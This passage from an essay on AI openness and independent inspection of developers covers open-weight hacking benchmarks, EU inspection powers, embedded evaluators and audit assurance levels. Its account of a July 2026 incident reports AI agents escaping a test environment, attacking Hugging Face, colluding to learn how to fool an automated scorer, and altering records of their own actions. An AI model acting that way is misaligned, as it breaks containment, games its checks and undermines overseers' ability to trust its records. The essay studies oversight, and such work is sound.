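The race in 2026 is close even though the leaders keep their models closed, so publishing does less extra harm than Bostrom's argument suggests, although earlier publication may partly explain why the race is so close. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* complained that OpenAI had become a credible competitor to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and that sharing its results made it easier for others to compete, including some who might care less about safety.

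Bostrom doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. Developers who share code will tend to build similar AIs, which may all have the same flaw. Even if the AIs balanced one another, he saw no guarantee that they would act in people's interests. He compared people's position to that of other early human species, which did not benefit from living alongside many competing members of our own.

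He was much keener on openness about safety methods, which he called "unambiguously good" as long as it didn't reveal too much else. People can deceive themselves about an AI's safety more easily than about its abilities, because feedback on its abilities is more objective. Outsiders are therefore especially useful for finding safety mistakes. He also welcomed openness about goals and governance, since it should help projects whose goals appeal to many people. Competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it.

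In his account, openness about what systems can do helps governments and the public prepare. But in one simple model he cites, developers take more risks when they know more about one another's progress. He considers data similar to code, though users' privacy is an added complication.

A developer could publish its code while AI is weak and stop before AI becomes dangerous, as Sutskever planned for OpenAI. Bostrom noted that this avoids many of the drawbacks of openness but also loses one of its main benefits, because a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not credibly committed to sharing advanced AI. Early openness is therefore weak evidence of a developer's later intentions.

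Bostrom was asking what would be good for the world, but his distinctions also weaken the first step of the objection to publishing. The best evidence of a developer's motives is often harmless to publish. The emails that revealed Sutskever's thinking, for example, would not have helped anyone build an AI. A developer who publishes only weights creates most of the danger of openness while providing only a small part of the evidence of its motives.

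The separation isn't complete, because somebody still has to check that the system matches the developer's documents. That person needs access to the model and its training records, but doesn't need to take copies away.

### How close published models are to the leaders

The objection matters more because published models are months, not years, behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed leaders by an average of four months since January. In October, it put the gap in hacking ability, which worries governments more, at six to seven months.

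The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result by matching each open model with the closed models that performed about as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short security tasks. AISI also had the models carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these tests probably make real attacks look easier than they are.

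Averages can hide larger gaps on the hardest work. The Decoder reported that AISI and its American counterpart tested another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at offensive hacking. It also helped with attacks, unhindered by its safeguards. Open and closed models are closer on defensive work. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested how well models turn threat reports into detection rules, and the best open and best closed models were within 0.04 of each other on every measure. If that pattern lasts, publishing weights may help defenders more than the attack scores alone suggest.

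Developers have started to treat hacking ability as a reason to restrict access. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai wrote in its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, that the ability "developed faster than we expected". It used the time to evaluate the model with vetted security partners, then released the weights for anyone to use. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

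Two weeks is long enough to warn some defenders but not to repair most of the world's software. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Firefox is open source, so its fixes can be public before then. GLM-5.3 produced attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers have always been able to study published fixes, but a cheap model that anyone can download makes this much easier, which makes publishing ordinary source code a little riskier too.

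The same family of models has also protected people. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. He is probably right about hospitals, but in this case an open model helped the victim defend itself against a closed developer's agents.

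AISI lists more ordinary benefits of openness. People can run an open model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without worrying that the company will withdraw it. Some safety research is possible only with the weights. But users can also remove a model's safeguards, and nobody can monitor what it does on a private machine.

The people who warn against open AI often have something to gain from secrecy. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) quotes Sutskever's later prediction that everyone would soon see open-sourcing AI as unwise. It also reports that other observers noted developers became more secretive just as their models became worth money. The warnings may still be right. Tests by AISI and Epoch AI, which don't sell closed models, support the concern about hacking. The tests don't show that publishing today's models would be catastrophic. Opponents of openness feared a catastrophe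 in 2010 and 2015, but they had much more powerful systems in mind.

### Letting a few people in

The opponent in the 2010 thread preferred controlled inspection but thought even this was risky, because a group that admits to having a powerful AI becomes a target for spies.

Theft is easier to prevent with weights than with the software that governments have inspected. With ArcSight, the worry was that a tester would remember a single mistake in its code. Nobody can memorise the 320 billion weights of GLM-5.3, so an inspector who works on the developer's locked machines cannot leave with the model. Ideas are harder to protect, because an improvement to a training method might fit on a page and an inspector could take it to a rival she later joined. The developer could reduce this risk by showing the most sensitive methods to fewer inspectors and barring those inspectors from working for competitors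 for a year or two.

Hibbard, in *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* (2023), rejected private auditors. He thought that control of humanity was at stake, which was too much to entrust to any small group, and that companies would capture auditors as they had captured regulators. Auditors would have to analyse an enormous amount of information anyway, so they might as well do it in public, where others could check that the work was thorough. He wanted developers to publish their source code, design documents and training procedures, along with the goals and instructions that owners give their systems. Any AI that communicated with the public over the internet without this transparency would lose its access.

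He thought democracies could enforce such a rule within their own borders, much as China blocks services it dislikes. The rule addresses his main fear, mass manipulation, because a company has to reach millions of people to manipulate them. It does much less to prevent hacking, because a criminal could use a downloaded model to write an attack without offering the model to the public, leaving the government no service to block.

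Capture is a serious problem, but several measures could make it less likely. The developer should not choose the inspectors or pay them directly. A levy on all large developers could pay for the work, although whoever distributed the money would have some influence. Several independent teams could also inspect the same system. As an invented example, suppose each team would find a serious problem, but has a 20 per cent chance of hiding it and a 2 per cent chance of leaking the developer's secrets. With three teams, the chance that they all hide it falls to 0.8 per cent, while the chance of a leak rises to about 6 per cent. With ten teams, the chance of a cover-up is practically zero, but the chance of a leak is about 18 per cent. In this example, three teams are much better than one, and ten are probably too many.

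The calculation assumes the teams are independent. If all three hope for more work from the same developer, they may all stay quiet for the same reason, and the public is hardly better off than with one team. It would be better to let people who distrust one another choose the teams. A report signed by both American and Chinese inspectors would be more credible than two reports from inspectors who both answered to the US government. Huawei's agreement with the British findings made them more credible in the same way.

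Rivals might also invent problems or mistakenly report a planted bias, as skilled investigators did in the sandbagging experiment. Publishing findings helps others catch false reports. If an inspector says that a model recommends its owner's products too often, she can publish her questions and scoring so that anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. Inspectors could withhold findings that would help attackers until the developer has fixed the problem. Bostrom also suggested a neutral third party to monitor progress at different organisations and help arbitrate disagreements, although he didn't say who everyone would accept.

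Even a good panel of a dozen inspectors with similar training will miss mistakes that the crowd of reviewers Hibbard wanted would catch. Publishing the developer's safety methods, as Bostrom recommended, would reduce this problem by letting anyone look for errors in them. The number of reviewers matters less for judging the developer's sincerity. A handful of honest people who can read its messages would probably learn more about its motives than a million people who can read only its code.

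### What the public still has to see

A developer can therefore be credible without open source, because it can give good evidence about its goals without giving everyone a working copy of its AI. But it can't keep everything private, because the public can trust inspectors only if it can judge them. People need to know what the developer says its AI is for, who the inspectors are, who chose and paid them, what they asked to see, what the developer refused to show, and what they found. Publishing these facts would do almost nothing to help a careless rival run the AI.

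This won't satisfy someone who trusts no inspector. They can be convinced only by evidence they can check themselves, or that someone they already trust can check without the developer's permission. Hibbard is right that the work has to be open to convince them, but that also makes it available to everyone else.

The drawbacks of opening a model shrink as it ages. If open-weight models trail the leaders by four to seven months, a closed model that is a year old can do little that people can't already do with a published one. Its developer could release the weights, the behaviour rules and messages from the time, and as much of the training data as privacy and copyright allow. If the developer had published a hash of each file when it launched the model, outsiders could confirm that the files hadn't changed since. They would learn only about the developer's past conduct, and rivals might pick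 up some useful methods. But the developer could not easily cite the danger of misuse as a reason to keep a model this old closed.

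## Who may inspect AI developers and what they may see

A developer that says it has opened itself to inspection may have let in a regulator that can fine it, or a consultancy it already does business with. Outsiders can compare these arrangements by asking who picks the inspectors, who pays them, what they see, what they may publish, and what happens if the developer refuses. By the end of 2026, European law allowed some inspections of AI developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered for several more.

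### What the law lets officials demand

The EU's AI Act gives officials two routes to a developer's source code. One, Article 74(13), covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The national authority that supervises these systems can demand the code, giving its reasons, if it needs the code to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements and has already found that tests and the provider's own data and documents are not enough. Officials therefore read the code last, which makes sense for a trained model because they can usually learn more from the data. The power will start to matter when the requirements for high-risk systems take effect.

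Article 92 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate risks on a European scale, or to check whether the provider is obeying the Act when the documents the Office has requested are not enough to tell. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint outside experts, who must be independent of AI providers, and the developer has no say in the choice. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

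Officials must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, so the public may learn what they conclude without seeing the evidence. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. After four months, it is too early to tell how thoroughly the Commission will inspect them or how hard developers will resist.

Two American states have approached the problem through auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of AI developers, so an inspection doesn't depend on a regulator becoming suspicious first. But an auditor who came every April would have learned nothing about the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 until the following spring. California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Registration can't make auditors competent, but they have more reason to be honest if misconduct could lose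 them future work.

### Inspectors by invitation

Most inspection of the leading developers is voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months instead of testing a finished model from outside. On 29 September both companies and other large technology firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would have or how they would report. A company could apparently keep this promise either by letting a team read its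 internal records or by hiring a firm to check a few documents.

Anthropic, the first developer to act, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. It has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

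A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns by trial and error from a score). Apollo will investigate whether models covertly work against their developer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems, but will also publish some findings.

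In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger thezvi who also criticised Anthropic's dropped pledge, approves of all four choices but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Altman had agreed to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but OpenAI's assessors get only the resources that OpenAI thinks each evaluation needs. The company presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly do fulfil the accord, which is so vague that it is much easier to satisfy than the promise.

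The British government's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with developers, often before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had worked with the British and American institutes as well as private groups. Outside assessors of its o3 model received early versions and the final candidates. Developers don't choose or pay the British institute's staff, but the institute has no legal power to demand a model.

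Testing before release also misses a good deal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and that they depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model. For example, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release, so a test that began when OpenAI was preparing a release would not have included it.

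### Who chooses and who pays

The developer decides whom to admit in all these voluntary arrangements, but the funding sources differ. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It can afford to forgo payment because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, as it announced that month.

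Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, so the arrangement may technically meet Anthropic's standard. But an Accenture consultant who finds something damaging at Anthropic could still cause trouble for colleagues who sell Anthropic's products.

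Goodfire's independence is also open to question, because Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like a contractor's. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. If the report is right, Goodfire gave up a lot to stay independent, which is a costly signal of the kind Spence described.

There are also very few inspectors. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, investigated the Hugging Face attack, and by October was investigating incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. An error in METR's methods could therefore affect what the public learns about both companies. METR's team at Anthropic has six people. Jacob Krell, a consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people can't audit a leading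 AI laboratory because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents, though he would rather have them than nobody. Britain had about 40 people examining Huawei's equipment, and they still could not read all the code.

### What the inspectors may see and say

Apollo Research has published the most about its terms of access. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They can see relevant code, data and training results, and question intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to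 withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can't publish anything based on what they say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But what employees say about why a company did something is the evidence most likely to reveal its motives, and the rule makes that evidence the hardest for Apollo to use.

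Employees may be cautious with inspectors anyway. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn of 2026 for what it said were breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs may say less to an inspector.

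Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what they disclose. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it offers evaluators deep access so that they can give the public reasoned conclusions. Attackers may also target inspectors. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and later probed its public systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

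Critics can reply that these dangers are a better reason to control what inspectors take away than what they look at. Brundage and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on auditing, suggest giving auditors monitored computers, and OpenAI already keeps its assessors on site. Such protections weaken the case for also letting the company choose whom inspectors interview. Limits are easier to justify for outsiders' private data and matters unrelated to the assessment, and an independent referee could decide those cases.

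If OpenAI refuses a request, Apollo can't fine it, but can tell the public what it was unable to assess and how redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI declines to attest to something an employee said, Apollo may report that as well. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights, and they are probably the most valuable part of the agreement. In Dye's model, silence protects a developer because outsiders don't know whether it has any evidence. Silence no longer offers that protection once an inspector reports that she asked for a particular record and the company refused. Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors sometimes do.

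Unlike an invited inspector, a court can compel disclosure. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Musk's lawsuit obtained messages that no embedded evaluator could publish, and California may be able to do the same if its case proceeds.

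### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack that prompted much of this activity also led to an unusually well-documented inspection. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well AI agents could exploit security flaws. Agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover that it was responsible until about a week after the breach. On 26 August OpenAI published an account of the incident. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate report the same day.

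METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its investigation at OpenAI. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the evidence. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent to one another, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

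OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. At first it supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators asked how it had made the selection and noted in their drafts that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and provided the larger set. If they had published after the first visit, they would have relied on about a fifth of the transcripts, all selected by OpenAI.

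The investigators also checked whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. OpenAI had supplied both sets of records, so a company determined to deceive them could have removed the same agents from both. But the check would have caught a careless omission, and it would have given a dishonest company much more to falsify.

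#### What the outside report added

The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers to the test, although press accounts had usually described the attack as an attempt to steal them. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, and many joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been communicating, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some also experimented with altering the records of their own actions.

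The investigators quoted the agents' reasoning, which shows that some agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. OpenAI's report had much less of this evidence. According to Forlini, one of its most specific details was a hypothetical example of a message an agent might have sent. She also noticed that the report omitted OpenAI's prompt to the agents. METR did not reproduce the prompt either, but reported that OpenAI had told each agent to exploit only one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. That makes it harder to blame the attack on careless instructions.

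#### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the agreed scope excluded both. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and how training had produced the behaviour. The public depends mostly on OpenAI for information about these matters, and OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings.

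According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would need to let investigators run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR and Redwood got the interviews and most of the transcripts. They could not run the prototype that led the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

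The investigators also had far too many transcripts to read themselves. Many ran to several million tokens. Even if the average was only one million, the set would contain about a billion words, and three people reading for six eight-hour days would get through about 0.2 per cent of it. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and its summaries sometimes understated how deceptive an agent in the transcripts had been. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule that out.

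OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. The published report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, which is very informative for readers who trust METR.

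METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgements during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Refusing payment can't solve this problem, because an inspector without legal powers still depends on companies' invitations. American air accident investigators have less reason to worry about this, since they can demand an airline's records by law.

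### How much assurance an audit gives

Even a careful inspection can leave a sceptic with good reason to doubt the company. Brundage and colleagues try to make this explicit with four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in how much an auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of a model, and some internal documents | Most of what the company says |
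| 2. Moderate | Months | Samples of training records and data, decision records, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3. High | Years | Everything relevant, including internal communications about safety | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus surprise inspections, hardware checks and several independently chosen teams | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat |

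Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These estimates may be low, since METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days on a single incident.

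OpenAI's pilots look closest to level 2. They last from six weeks to a few months, and assessors can see training data and talk to staff, but only within an agreed scope. The Hugging Face investigators had detailed evidence about a few days and very little about the rest of the company, so their investigation doesn't fit neatly into any level. Brundage and colleagues had warned in January about this kind of gap, where an audit can correctly find that a company's best-known product is well controlled but miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company, such as an internal prototype.

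Level 2 auditors assume that the developer isn't deceiving them, which is a serious limitation for anyone who doubts its sincerity. They can find negligence, cherry-picked results and rules that staff ignore, but their reports can't prove that the developer is honest, because the auditors assumed it from the start. Brundage and colleagues don't require inspectors to be paid by someone other than the developer until level 3, where auditors also begin to catch most deliberate concealment.

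### Safety, compliance and whom the system serves

Few of these inspectors have the job of finding out whom an AI system is built to serve. Inspectors under the EU's rules mainly check compliance and, for general-purpose models, large-scale risks. Audits that a state requires by law normally check compliance too. The British institute tests for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

The embedded evaluators come closer, because they can see how the developer trained its models, but they too ask mostly about safety. Apollo tests whether a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. If OpenAI's managers had secretly trained a model to favour the company, the model would be carrying out their intentions and could pass that test. Apollo's staff might notice something odd in the training data, but they would be looking for something else. The Hugging Face investigators likewise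 learned a great deal about why the agents acted as they did, but had no mandate to ask whether OpenAI had put speed ahead of safety. California's attorney general did accuse OpenAI of having a culture that favoured growth and rapid development over safety and accountability.

Outsiders can also measure how much developers disclose publicly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies on 100 indicators about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. In the 2025 edition the average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, but the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were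 especially secretive about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models on users.

The index gives developers points for disclosing information, whatever it reveals. A company that said it had trained its model to promote its own products would deserve the point for saying so. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a developer's purposes are good, but it means the developer has made more public statements that someone could show to be false.

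Developers and evaluators could add the missing question without a new kind of inspection. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. A developer could add the claim that it has not trained any model to favour itself, its owners or a government. Evaluators would then have a reason to look for favouritism in a model's internal versions as well as its public one. If the developer declined to make the claim, the evaluators could publish that too.
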